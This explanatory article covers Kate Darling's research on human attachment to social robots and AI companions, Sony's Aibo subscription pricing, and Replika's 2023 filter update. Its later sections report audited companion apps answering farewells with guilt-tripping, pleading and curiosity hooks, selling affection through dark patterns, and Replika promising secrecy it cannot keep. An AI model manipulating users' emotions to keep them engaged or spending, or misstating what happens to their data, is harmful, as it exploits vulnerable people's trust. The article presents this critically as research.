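# Kate Darling on emotional manipulation, privacy and companion robots

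## Who is Kate Darling, and why does she expect people to bond with machines?

Kate Darling researches how people respond to robots and what those responses should mean for design and law. She argues that people bond with machines that act socially, even when they know the machines feel nothing, and that companies can exploit this bond to sell things, gather personal data and shape behaviour.

Kate Darling worked in law and economics before she turned to robots. Her website lists a law degree, a doctorate from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology (ETH Zurich) and research on economic incentives in copyright and patent systems. As a graduate student she got to know people from robotics labs, bought a robot baby dinosaur, and ended up with a different career from the one she had planned. She taught a robot ethics course at Harvard Law School with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and spent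 about fifteen years studying human-robot interaction at the MIT Media Lab. Her book *The New Breed* came out in 2021, with a Penguin paperback in 2022. In September 2023 the AI Institute announced that it had hired her from MIT (*AI Institute Launches Ethics Research*, 2023). The organisation, now called the Robotics and AI Institute, develops robots itself, and Darling leads its Robotics, Ethics, and Society team.

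Much of Darling's work concerns social robots, physical machines built to interact with people through social cues such as voice, gaze, gesture or movement. An AI companion is a chatbot or virtual character sold as a friend, partner or confidant, with or without a body. People respond to both with anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. *The New Breed* deals mainly with robots that have bodies, because Darling thinks a body has effects of its own. But a body can't fully explain why people bond with machines, since people confided in ELIZA, a text-only chatbot of the 1960s.

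### Movement, voice, names and stories

People have long anthropomorphised animals, teddy bears and even, as Darling told an audience at Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy, "smiley faces on paper". Robots provoke this response more strongly because they move. Humans evolved to scan their surroundings for other agents, she argues, so the brain handles an object that moves by itself differently from a tool that sits still. In MIT Media Lab's *Do Robots Need a Code of Ethics?* she says only that brains "may be" hardwired to read life and intent into such movement. Her caution is appropriate because her evidence is mostly everyday observation, such as owners naming their robot vacuum cleaners and feeling sorry for them when they get stuck.

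Voice and gesture add to the effect. In an interview with the German film site kinofenster.de, *Robots will not be able to replace human beings on the social level*, Darling describes testing virtual assistants at home. Her toddler had almost no interest in the ones inside a static speaker but responded to Jibo, a robot shaped a little like the Pixar lamp, which swivels its head towards whoever is talking. A robot doesn't have to look human to have this effect, and a close resemblance can spoil it, because people then expect it to move like a human and notice when it doesn't (roboticists call this the uncanny valley). Good designers put recognisable expressions into a clearly non-human form, as cartoon animators have done for a century.

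Darling also expects people's responses to a machine to depend on what they hear about it. In Hidden Brain's *Could You Kill A Robot*, a public-radio interview, she mentions hospital robots that deliver medicine and are little more than boxes on wheels. Companies told her that staff are more forgiving when the robot has a nameplate reading "Betsy". Staff then say that Betsy made a mistake, rather than that the stupid machine doesn't work. Darling says she has no data on this. Soldiers have given names, medals and funerals to bomb-disposal robots that no one designed to be lovable. Darling suspects that the situation largely explains this, since the robot goes into danger in a person's place.

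None of these people believe that the machine is alive. Darling says they respond to the cue automatically, even when they know how the machine works. She told Freethink's *Meet MIT's Kate Darling* about showing PARO, a robot baby seal that nursing homes use with dementia patients, to colleagues who build social robots. They cooed over it like anyone else. At Duke she described a study in which researchers taught children about social robots. Explaining the mechanics did not change how much the children trusted the robot, and lessons on ethics and society, including the incentives behind such robots, made only "a slight difference". If that holds more widely, telling users that a companion is "just a program" will do little to protect them.

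### The mallet experiment

Darling's best-known evidence began with an exercise that she and a friend, Hannes Gassert, staged at the Lift conference in Geneva. They gave five robot dinosaurs to groups of participants, who named them, played with them and put on a small fashion show. After about an hour, the organisers produced a hammer and a hatchet and asked the groups to torture and kill the dinosaurs. The participants refused. They also could not bring themselves to hit another group's dinosaur to save their own, and one woman who tried ended up petting it. Someone took a hatchet to one of the robots only after the organisers threatened to destroy them all. Darling rightly calls the setting nonscientific. People who have just dressed up an expensive toy in front of an audience have several reasons besides empathy not to destroy it.

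Darling, Nandy and Breazeal ran a controlled version, reported in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (2015). They recruited 101 people aged 18 to 57 through university mailing lists and showed each a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect. The toy moved for some subjects and stayed still for others. Some subjects read nothing about it, while others read that it was called Frank, that he was friendly and easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. A third group read about a nameless "object" that had been around the lab for months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The researchers randomly assigned subjects to the six combinations of movement and story, with 16 to 18 people in each. The experimenter then fixed the toy to a board with a magnet, handed the subject a mallet and told them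 to strike it.

The researchers mainly measured the time between the end of the instruction and the blow. They scored a refusal as one second longer than the longest hesitation they had recorded. Afterwards the subjects filled in parts of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a standard questionnaire on empathy as a lasting trait.

Stories slowed people down. The average wait was 3.5 seconds with no story, 5.4 seconds for Frank and 6.1 seconds for the nameless object, and the gap between the two stories was not significant. Taken one at a time, the story effects are fragile. Each only just passed the usual 5 per cent threshold, on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone; a two-tailed test would probably have missed both. The result is firmer when the two stories are pooled and the robots split by movement:

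| | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Still robot | 6.45 seconds | 2.58 seconds |
| Moving robot | 5.05 seconds | 4.44 seconds |

The difference survived a correction for multiple comparisons when the robot was still. It was not significant when the robot moved, and movement on its own had no significant effect, which is awkward for Darling because she puts so much weight on movement. She and her colleagues suggest that some subjects may have disliked bugs, or that the toy's crude scuttling disappointed people who had just read about its personality. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. Darling describes the findings more neatly in interviews. She told kinofenster.de that people hesitated especially when the robot had a name and a personified backstory. The paper supports the effect of a backstory but not an added effect of the name, since a story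 about a nameless object worked just as well.

Empathy made a clearer difference. Subjects who scored high on empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others, waited 6.4 seconds on average, against 3.6 for those who scored low. Two other scales, for identifying with fictional characters and for becoming distressed at others' misfortunes, showed no significant effect. The difference in waiting times suggests that people weren't hesitating only to avoid breaking something valuable, since that wouldn't explain why more compassionate subjects waited longer. Among those who saw a still robot, empathic concern also went with longer hesitation when there was a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not when there wasn't (−0.12). One subject reported feeling sympathy for Frank because both had been at the lab for only a few months.

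Because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, the experiment can show that a few sentences on a sheet of paper changed how people treated an identical robot. It cannot show the kind of attachment that matters for a companion product, because the encounter was short, the toy was new to the setting, and nobody in the study had lived with the robot, told it secrets or paid to keep it. Pausing for a few seconds before hitting a robot is also far from feeling affection for it.

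Later work tests a wider range of robot behaviour, but not over much longer periods. In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (2024), Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić ran an online study with 220 people in which a robot got steadily worse at a shopping task while telling a funny, sad or neutral story. The sad story made people more willing to help it throughout. People with more experience of robots were also more willing to help, which is weak evidence that the response is not just novelty that will wear off. But the researchers recommend such stories for short-term interactions. For bonds that last months or years, Darling relies on real cases involving soldiers, pet robots and vacuum cleaners, which lack a comparison group.

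### Why animals are the better comparison

In *The New Breed*, Darling proposes comparing robots to animals. Most public discussion compares them to people, which she thinks is a mistake because it leads people to assume that robots must eventually replace humans, at work or in someone's affections. Like robots, animals sense, decide, act and learn differently from humans. People used oxen to plough, pigeons to carry messages and dolphins to find mines because those animals could do things that people couldn't. Darling does not claim that robots and animals are the same, and writes that animals feel, while robots suffer "no differently than a kitchen blender".

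Darling's comparison of robots to animals makes attachment to a robot companion look ordinary. She told Kozlov, in *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, that when an uncle gets a dog, nobody worries that it will replace his human relationships. Before pets became common, people also thought it silly to have feelings for animals, and she wonders whether history is repeating itself. After ChatGPT appeared, she took the same view of chatbots, telling Pérez Colomé, in *Kate Darling, robot expert*, that "we shouldn't laugh at people who fall in love with a machine" because it is "going to be all of us".

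She also thinks the attachment can do some good. *How Robots Can Help Kids Develop Social Skills*, an extract from her book, describes the Huggable, a blue robot bear that helped put young patients at ease at Boston Children's Hospital. Yale researchers found that small children learning English were too embarrassed to make mistakes in front of the class, but worried less when they practised with Keepon, a yellow robot bird. She thinks this is because a robot, like an animal, cannot judge anyone. Darling also describes an autistic boy who rarely made eye contact with his therapist of many years. The researchers put a robot dinosaur on the table for five minutes. The boy cheered it on, glanced at the therapist to share the joke, and kept talking to her after the robot was gone.

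Darling writes that in such studies robots "consistently perform better than people or screens", a strong claim for the cases she describes. The example of the boy covers one child in one session. The Huggable had a remote operator and a member of staff beside it, so the children were hardly alone with a machine. The examples do support a narrower claim that is still useful to her, that under supervision a bond with a robot can draw a child towards other people.

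The animal comparison has critics. An academic review that shares the book's title, *The New Breed*, questions whether anyone should want to repeat people's inconsistent treatment of animals with robots, and notes that Darling acknowledges limits to the analogy. For companion products, a more important difference is that a robot, unlike a dog, has a manufacturer that can change its behaviour after the sale.

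### Turkle's objection

Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has studied children with social robots and wrote *Alone Together*, thinks the companionship itself is harmful. In a New York Times piece quoted by MIT News, she argues that machines "have not known the arc of a human life", that they feel nothing of the loss or love people describe to them, and that their talk about life belongs to "the realm of the as-if". She is at least as worried about the effect on people. While engineers program machines to appear more empathic, she writes, the human task is the struggle "to remain genuinely empathic ourselves". She told the Washington Post, in remarks carried in HotAir's *Social robots* (2015), that she feared people would buy robots to look after children and the elderly, which she thinks humans ought to do. She called the pretence of love and friendship "toxic" for children. In October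 2026 she appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Artificial Intimacy*, whose subtitle includes a reference to machines that "pursue our attachment".

Turkle and Darling agree on much of the psychology. Zuckerman reports in *Kate Darling on robot ethics* (2013) that Darling was already citing Turkle's evidence that children tell robots apart from stuffed animals. They disagree about what a bond with a robot displaces. Darling told kinofenster.de that robots neither can nor should replace humans socially. She said people already manage many kinds of relationship with one another and with animals, and could add robots "as a new type of relationship without blinking an eye".

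The mallet experiment has no bearing on whether robots add to human contact or reduce it, which is a question of fact. The case of the autistic boy supports Darling. But she concedes that a robot might be "better than nothing" in overcrowded classrooms, where children get little time alone with a teacher, and this is exactly the situation Turkle fears. A school or care home that is short of staff may buy a robot as a supplement and then find that it can manage without hiring anyone. Darling replies that replacing people with robots is a choice, and that people can refuse it. That is true, but the child or elderly resident rarely gets to make that choice.

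Turkle would also object to a child learning about love from a robot that only performs it, even if the robot displaced nobody. The comparison with pets does not fully answer this objection, because a dog's affection, whatever it amounts to, is not a performance that a company designed. Darling's better answer is that people can enjoy a response they know is artificial, as they do with a Pixar film. That works for an adult with a robot seal, but it is less certain to work for a small child, or for a product whose maker would rather the user forgot that the response is artificial.

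## How does she think companies could turn attachment into sales and data?

Darling's first worry is that makers of companion robots could profit from users' attachment to them. In an extract from *The New Breed* on Literary Hub, she discusses Spike Jonze's 2013 film *Her*, in which Theodore, a middle-aged divorcé, falls in love with Samantha, an AI voice assistant. He is distraught when Samantha briefly goes offline without warning. Darling imagines a different plot, in which the company issues a compulsory update, tells users that Samantha no longer works on their devices, and makes them pay $20,000 for an upgrade or lose her. Darling thinks Theodore would empty his savings to pay.

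Darling argues that as people grow fond of a companion, they become willing to pay more to buy it or to avoid losing it. The company controls the software that keeps the companion going, so it can charge for continued contact. Darling notes that an economist might even want the company to charge, since the owners are getting something they value. She doesn't expect every company to take advantage of its customers' attachment.

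The company's control of the software matters as much as the owner's love. In the film *Her*, Theodore can't get Samantha from anyone else, whereas a dog owner can change vets or buy a cheaper brand of food. In *Kate Darling*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast recorded shortly before the pandemic, Darling said that many people who bought the home robot Jibo became very attached to it, while most others couldn't see why they would need one. If the bond forms only after the sale, buyers can't know beforehand how much they would pay to keep it.

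### What Sony charged for Aibo

Darling's main real-world example is Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Sony sold more than 150,000 of the early versions between 1999 and 2006, according to CP24's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy 'aibo'* (2026), and then dropped the line. Some owners had become very attached to their dogs by the time Sony stopped repairing them, as iFixit's *The Saddest Repair* describes. Darling has the "deaths" of these dogs in mind when she discusses the model Sony launched in 2018.

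The new Aibo does part of its computing on Sony's servers and needs a cloud subscription for its full range of behaviour. Sony (2018) priced the robot dog at $2,899.99 in the United States, including three years of the subscription. Darling calls those years free, though the purchase price arguably covered them. When she wrote the book, Sony had not announced what would happen after the three years. She thought a subscription made sense, because it put the server costs on people who kept using the robot instead of charging every buyer up front. But she asked whether the later fee would reflect those costs or what a household would pay to keep its companion "alive".

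For years, Sony's American terms did not state how much the cloud service would cost after the first three years. Sony (2024) told buyers that they would then have to pay any periodic fees, if the service was still offered, and that network services could change or end at any time.

Japanese buyers paid separately for Aibo's cloud service from the start. IBTimes UK's *The robo-companionship of Sony's Aibo dog requires an expensive cloud subscription service* reported a launch price of 198,000 yen for the dog, plus 90,000 yen for three years of cloud service or 2,980 yen a month. In 2024 Notebookcheck gave service prices of 99,000 and 3,278 yen. Both are exactly 10 per cent higher, which is Japan's consumption tax rate, so the pre-tax prices may not have changed. CDRinfo reported that Sony also planned an optional premium plan at 1,480 yen a month from June 2019.

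The best evidence for the fee after three years is a post on an owners' forum. In a reply to DCV in *New ERS-1000 for use in Europe*, an owner in Australia put the cost for a Japanese Aibo at around $1,000 for the first three years and around $300 a year after that. The American renewal price is less certain. KEYi Robot, a rival seller, gives $300 a year in *Is the Sony Aibo Robot Dog on Amazon* but $99 to $299 in *2025 Aibo ERS-1000 Review*.

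A company that wanted to exploit attachment could keep the fee low while owners bonded with the dog and then raise it. The forum owner's limited figures suggest that didn't happen, since the yearly cost fell from about $333 to about $300. They don't show that the fee follows server costs, because Sony could have set it high from the beginning. Owners also didn't face Theodore's choice. The same owner used an Aibo for a year without the cloud, and it still worked, but the lack of software updates and language settings was "a big drawback".

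The pressure on owners may be greater now. In June 2026 Sony announced it would stop selling the dog in Japan when stock ran out, but would keep technical support and the cloud plans that store the dogs' memories. One fan quoted by CP24 had "been in a daze" since hearing the news. The Altoona Mirror's *Sony's dog robot offers companionship* (2026) reported that Sony had sold out of Aibos and ended production by late November. Owners therefore can't buy a new replacement, and Sony no longer needs a low fee to attract buyers to this model. But Sony says the Aibo business will continue, which gives it a reason to keep existing owners happy.

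### A worked example of the two prices

In an invented example, 1,000 people own a robot dog, and the servers cost the company $60 per dog each year. When the included service runs out, 500 owners would pay at most $100 a year to continue, 400 would pay up to $400, and 100 would pay up to $1,000. A company that priced by cost might charge $75. If it priced by attachment, it would charge $400, the most profitable single fee, even though half the owners would give up the service.

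| Yearly fee | Owners who keep the service | Company's profit | Value to owners beyond what they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 for everyone | 1,000 | $15,000 | $235,000 |
| $400 for everyone | 500 | $170,000 | $60,000 |
| Each owner's own maximum | 1,000 | $250,000 | $0 |

At $400, the less attached owners lose something they valued at more than it cost to provide. If the company could charge each owner the most they would pay, everyone would keep the dog, but the company would take the whole value of the bond. To do that, it would have to know how attached each person was. A robot that logs how often its owner plays with it could help the company guess.

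### Real cases and thought experiments

Darling uses ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that wasn't built to sell anything, to show that a machine can affect beliefs as well as spending. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, said he meant it as a parody to show how superficial communication between people and machines was. Users grew attached to it anyway, and he later warned that people might adopt the worldview of computers and their programmers. For a commercial case, Darling points to bots on dating apps that pose as people and praise products to their "crushes". She says the legal scholar Ian Kerr foresaw this kind of manipulation in 2003.

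People will spend a lot on pets they love. Darling reports that Americans spent nearly $37 billion on pet food and treats in 2019, and that vets offer kidney transplants for $6,500. This spending is weak evidence of exploitation, because most of it buys something useful for the animal. The Victorian thieves who held dogs for ransom exploited the owners' attachment, so they are a closer parallel to Darling's version of the film *Her*.

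Darling uses the example of weddings, for which caterers and photographers charge more than for other events. She accepts that the higher prices may partly reflect the extra care and risk, but she also draws on Rebecca Mead's *One Perfect Day* to argue that the wedding industry invented many of the "traditions" couples now pay for, from the diamond ring to the honeymoon. If a company can create a desire and then charge for satisfying it, a customer's willingness to pay is a poor guide to how much the product benefits them.

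An early version of the Fitbit activity tracker displayed a flower that grew as its wearer took more steps, which drew on the instinct to nurture. This is a harder case because the flower helped users, who generally want to walk more when they buy a fitness tracker. Darling asks what else such a design could get people to do, and for whose benefit. It would become emotional manipulation if it used their feelings to steer their choices towards someone else's interest. In a talk reported in Vice's *Living With Robots Will Change Humans in Unexpected Ways*, she mentioned that people gave change to panhandling robots built for research or fundraising.

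Her other examples are thought experiments. The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog imagines a family's beloved robot vacuum cleaner, Rocco, looking up with big, sad eyes and asking for a software upgrade. Darling imagines a children's reading robot whose vocabulary grows to include "Happy Meal", so that a child hears an advert as part of a lesson. She also imagines a sex robot that offers in-app purchases, or extra features for a fee, "in the heat of the moment". Even an adult who understands the offer may be in a bad position to refuse it at that moment.

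Some evidence supports the reading robot example. In a second Lex Fridman Podcast interview, in October 2022, Darling described a project by Daniella DiPaola and Anastasia Ostrowski that she advised on. They asked children who had interacted with social robots whether a robot should be allowed to market things through casual conversation, or whether it should make clear that a company was advertising. Most preferred casual conversation. Some explained that the robot knew them better than the company did and would only suggest things they liked. These children had not connected the robot with the company behind it, and Darling suspects that adults subconsciously make the same mistake. She also noted that a human influencer can turn down a sponsor whose product seems bad for people, whereas a bot will promote whatever its owner wants.

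### What a robot can learn about its owner

Darling's privacy argument begins with the data that robots collect from their surroundings. Sony's robot dog Aibo, for example, has two front-facing cameras and four microphones, according to Notebookcheck. CDRinfo reports that a software update let owners register the faces and names of up to ten people, view the dog's map of their home and read reports on its daily interactions. These features make sense for a dog meant to find and greet people, but they also create a record of who lives in a house and how it is laid out, though that is not evidence that Sony has misused anything.

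Darling also suggested, in the talk reported by Vice, that a home assistant might draw out personal details that someone would not willingly enter into a database. In *Robots will not be able to replace human beings* she said that companies or governments could benefit from such disclosures. By 2022 she expected large language models to make the problem worse, because people would talk to agents without caring or consciously knowing that the machine was recording them. Her argument is plausible given what people told ELIZA, but she doesn't cite an experiment comparing what people tell a robot with what they type into a form.

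She also said that some robotic children's toys had already been banned "for this reason", but didn't name them. The best-known toy that fits is My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected talking doll that Germany's Federal Network Agency banned in February 2017 as a concealed listening device. If Darling meant Cayla, the ban supports her concern about recording better than the one about persuasion, because the regulator objected to a hidden microphone that could transmit a child's conversations, whether or not the doll encouraged the child to talk.

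People can also suspect surveillance where there is none, as they did with Marty, a robot that roams the aisles of Stop & Shop supermarkets looking for spills. Marty is about six feet tall and has large googly eyes, but Darling says it doesn't look at people. DiPaola noticed complaints about it on Facebook and ran what Darling calls a "quick and dirty" analysis of Twitter posts. The biggest spike in negative mentions came when the chain threw the robots a birthday party with free cake. The researchers then ran a poll on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Respondents complained that Marty was a surveillance robot, was creepy and got in the way.

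The researchers cancelled a planned study when the pandemic began, so the only evidence is an informal poll, which can't establish how common the mistake is among shoppers. Darling wonders whether the eyes made people feel watched. If they did, people may be judging a robot's surveillance by its appearance, and a more charming robot could record a great deal without making them suspicious.

Darling admits she has little personal reason to object to data collection. She told the Lex Fridman Podcast that she keeps an Amazon Echo at home and likes being able to reorder nappies without specifying the brand. But she worries about companies combining many people's data and using it, for example, to target poorer people with "scammy loans". In the 2022 interview she recalled an advertising analyst who claimed that three unrelated questions were enough to work out which menstrual product a woman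 used. A company can make that kind of guess about someone who has shared very little because it has so much data from other people. Darling thinks transparency and consent help, but people can't consent on behalf of others who are harmed by their data.

### When an informed adult agrees to pay

Darling thinks it is clearly exploitative to target inexperienced children, or parents who don't know which therapies have scientific support. It is harder to say what is wrong when an adult knows how a robot works, enjoys its company and agrees to pay for it.

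A defender of the free market would say that this adult is the best judge of what the companionship is worth. Many products sell for far more than they cost to make, and the prospect of profit persuades companies to develop them. That matters for social robots because the company that made Jibo and another home robot company, Anki, both closed. Lex Fridman, who interviewed Darling, added that companies would have to respect privacy because people wouldn't let a robot they distrusted into their homes. He thought companies should charge for robots so that they didn't depend on advertisers.

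Darling liked the idea of a self-contained robot that people simply buy, but she doubted that companies would go in that direction soon. She also doubted that one scandal would put customers off, because they might assume that such things only happen to "a bad person". More generally, she objects to a completely free market because of information asymmetry, meaning that the company knows things the customer doesn't. This is a good objection when buyers don't know about a later fee or what happens to their recordings. It doesn't cover informed adults, and Darling concedes in *The New Breed* that some people who understand exactly what is going on might still bankrupt themselves for a social robot.

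For these people, Darling relies on the lesson of the wedding industry. When whole industries work to manipulate preferences, she doesn't trust the market to protect people just because they want what it sells. This reply is stronger, but it also applies to much ordinary commerce. By itself, it would count against the honeymoon as well as the $20,000 upgrade. Darling asks where to draw the line between the two but doesn't answer.

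One could judge whether such a deal is fair by asking when the owner learned the terms and how easily they could leave, though this test goes beyond anything Darling proposes. Someone who knows from the start that a robot dog costs $300 a year, and who could move its memories to another provider, may be paying a lot for affection, but the deal looks fair. In Darling's version of *Her*, the company changes the terms after Theodore has fallen in love and gives him no other way to keep Samantha. The Americans who bought an Aibo before Sony set a renewal price fall somewhere in between. They knew a fee might follow, but not how much it would be or how fond of the dog they would become.

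That test still has gaps. A sex robot's maker could publish all its prices in advance and still make its offers in the heat of the moment. The test also wouldn't protect someone who understood the terms, could have left, and still spent the rent money on a robot. Protecting that person would mean overriding an informed choice. Darling doesn't want people to be laughed at for falling in love with machines, but she leaves open when the law should stop them from spending money on that attachment.

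## Have companion products borne out her warnings?

In the discussion after her talk at Duke University on 5 February 2026 (event page, *The Future of Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026), Darling said that some companion apps had used emotional cues to drive paid upgrades, and that users had felt real distress when those features disappeared. Duke Sanford, which reported her remarks, didn't name the apps. She also called it "really dangerous and problematic" that people think their relationship is with the AI agent, presumably because they overlook the company behind it.

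These remarks concern products that millions of people already use, unlike her thought experiments about a pleading vacuum cleaner or a robot that advertises to children. Researchers have since examined several of these products, though nearly all are chatbots.

### Replika in February 2023

The clearest case of distress over a lost feature involves Replika, an AI companion that users can set up as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. The company Luka launched it in 2017, and it had more than 20 million downloads by early 2023. Harvard University's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

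In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italian users' personal data, citing the lack of age checks and the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The same month, Luka added filters and scripted replies that shut down much of the app's erotic role-play. Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues describe the aftermath in *I tell him everything that I do* (2025), a study of Replika's largest Reddit forum. Users complained that the filters had changed their companions' personalities as well as the erotic role-play. One described feeling love, hatred and bitterness towards what Replika had become. Forum members call it "Post Update Blues" when an update leaves a companion forgetful, cold or hostile.

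It isn't clear how much the Italian order contributed to the change. Luka told forum members that it restricted explicit content for safety and to comply with Apple's and Google's app store rules. Some users thought the company was mainly protecting its business.

The episode resembles Darling's version of the film *Her* in that Luka controlled the software, so it could change someone's partner overnight and the user couldn't take that partner elsewhere. Some people tried to rebuild their companions on rival apps. One who had made a copy on each of four apps said none met expectations.

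But Luka didn't sell a $20,000 upgrade. It took away something its customers valued and gave them a reason to cancel, and forum members urged one another to "vote with their wallets". According to the Australian website Citro, Replika later restored erotic role-play for some people who had registered before 2023. Luka did make money from the feature, which it reserved for subscribers in later versions of the app. The episode supports Darling on the strength of attachment and on the company's control, but it doesn't show that Luka removed the feature in order to sell it back.

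There is better evidence that Replika routinely charged for intimacy. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024), a privacy review, noted that users could pay to upgrade their relationship status to "Romantic Partner". One forum member complained that the app lured people into romance with blurred, paywalled messages, then filtered anything beyond kissing and hugging. The complaint is one person's account, but it describes the kind of sale Darling talked about at Duke.

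### What the apps do when someone says goodbye

Companies can also profit by prolonging conversations, because most companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye instead of just closing the app in between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations, and the share rose above half among highly engaged users. These farewells let an app detect when a user is about to leave.

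The researchers audited the six most-downloaded companion apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of them sorted the 1,200 replies by hand.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59 per cent of the farewells, Talkie to 57 per cent, Replika to 31 per cent, Character.ai to 26.5 per cent and Chai to 13.5 per cent. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, gave none. The overall share in the October 2025 version of the paper is 37.4 per cent, but this excludes Flourish and would be 31.2 per cent across all six apps. The phrase "nearly half" remains in that version's closing discussion, apparently from an earlier draft.

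De Freitas and his co-authors found six tactics and tested five of them in experiments, registering their analysis plans in advance. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a purpose-built companion called Jessie. They then had to send a farewell, after which they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. Jessie replied to the farewell with either a polite goodbye or one of the five tactics, using wording from the audit. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

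| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average stay after the farewell | Messages sent after the farewell | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
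| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Acts as if the user can't leave | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignores the farewell | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The audit shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used more than one tactic.

Every tactic kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. The most effective was the hint: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People sent about 16 times as many further messages after the hint as after the polite goodbye, though the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 14. The multiple is so large because most people left almost at once after a polite goodbye. The hint kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

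The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while pushier replies made some of them angry enough to argue. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. When Jessie kept pleading, one person reassured it, "You have been more than enough."

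In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. Guilt explained none of the extra engagement in the first experiment, so participants were probably not staying out of fondness for Jessie. The results fit Darling's view that people respond to social cues automatically, but they don't test her claim that attachment gives a company leverage. Testing that claim would require people who had known their companion for months.

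Manipulation can also drive customers away. Replies that pleaded with users or treated them as unable to leave made people much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and hold the company legally liable. The hint had none of these effects, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. These results suggest that customers would punish companies for crude pleading but not for the hint, which kept people longest, so their distrust might not keep companies in line as well as Lex Fridman expected. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a more recent summary of the research, adds that curiosity has less effect when people perceive manipulative intent, so learning to recognise the hint might offer some protection.

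The audit used short conversations with a simulated user, so it can't show how an app treats someone who has used it for a year. The experiments measured extra minutes and stated intentions, not spending or cancellations. A manipulative reply doesn't prove that anyone at the company asked for it, since a language model could have picked up pleading from the human writing in its training data. Flourish's clean record suggests, though, that companies can prevent such replies.

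### How the apps ask for money

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct support for Darling's remark about paid upgrades. In November 2025 the team examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script in each app, creating an account, trying the features, buying a subscription and cancelling it. The team then searched the recordings of these sessions for dark patterns, which are design features that steer users into acting in the company's interest and against their own.

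They counted 276, of which 87 involved missing, unclear or misleading information and 100 involved the way an app presented choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The other 89 didn't fit the researchers' existing categories. Much of this is familiar from free mobile games. All five apps sold a virtual currency, which makes it harder to keep track of real spending, and Linky had slot-machine games.

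Other designs relied on the user's relationship with the companion. Paradot announced that a character was forming memories, then showed a sales pitch when the user clicked to see them. It also promised that paying would make the companion "smarter, more emotionally aware". Replika displayed the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens, and the avatar expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. Replika, Linky and Paradot all assigned levels to the relationship, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy".

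The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included the words "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats. Paradot produced only a picture of the character with a blank expression.

This is good evidence that companies use affection as a sales technique. It doesn't show how well the technique works, because the researchers recorded what the apps displayed, not how customers responded. Some Google Play reviewers complained that they had paid and still couldn't use the promised features, so the problems weren't confined to the test accounts. But those accounts were new, and the user was always a man looking for a female character. Each reply to the threat of cancellation was a single message, and another attempt might have produced a different one. The apps may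 also have changed since November 2025.

The researchers sometimes disagreed about what counted as a dark pattern, mostly about when ordinary selling becomes manipulation. One example was a character thanking the user for a purchase. Darling has the same difficulty separating the honeymoon from the $20,000 upgrade.

### What people tell Replika

Darling also worries about what people will confide in a companion. Henriksen and colleagues studied this in 111 posts and 4,401 comments collected from the Replika forum in May 2024. Users described confiding in their companions about their mental health, sexual preferences and private lives. One shared every detail of each day, which the companion wrote up in its diary. Others wanted to connect Replika to their calendars and health apps so it could play a larger part in their lives.

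Rauh and colleagues saw diary entries in the app that seemed designed to prompt more personal disclosure. They also found that the privacy policies of Linky and Nomi allowed the companies to use data for "any purpose".

The forum posts are mixed evidence on whether people forget the company. Members knew about Luka, argued with its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, and called themselves "test bunnies" for its updates. But one felt that Luka had exploited the companion as well as the users. Another reported that Replika sometimes promised during erotic conversations not to disclose anything to Luka, which it had no obvious way of ensuring because Luka runs the app. People can evidently distrust a company and still trust the companion it operates. The posts support that version of Darling's warning better than the claim that users don't know who owns the product.

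The study also describes harms that have little to do with sales or data. Some users said their companions had broken up with them or turned hostile. One user was shaken when a companion declared its love and then started talking about divorce. Luka had no obvious reason to want this, so it looks more like unreliable software than manipulation, though it hurt because the user was attached to the companion.

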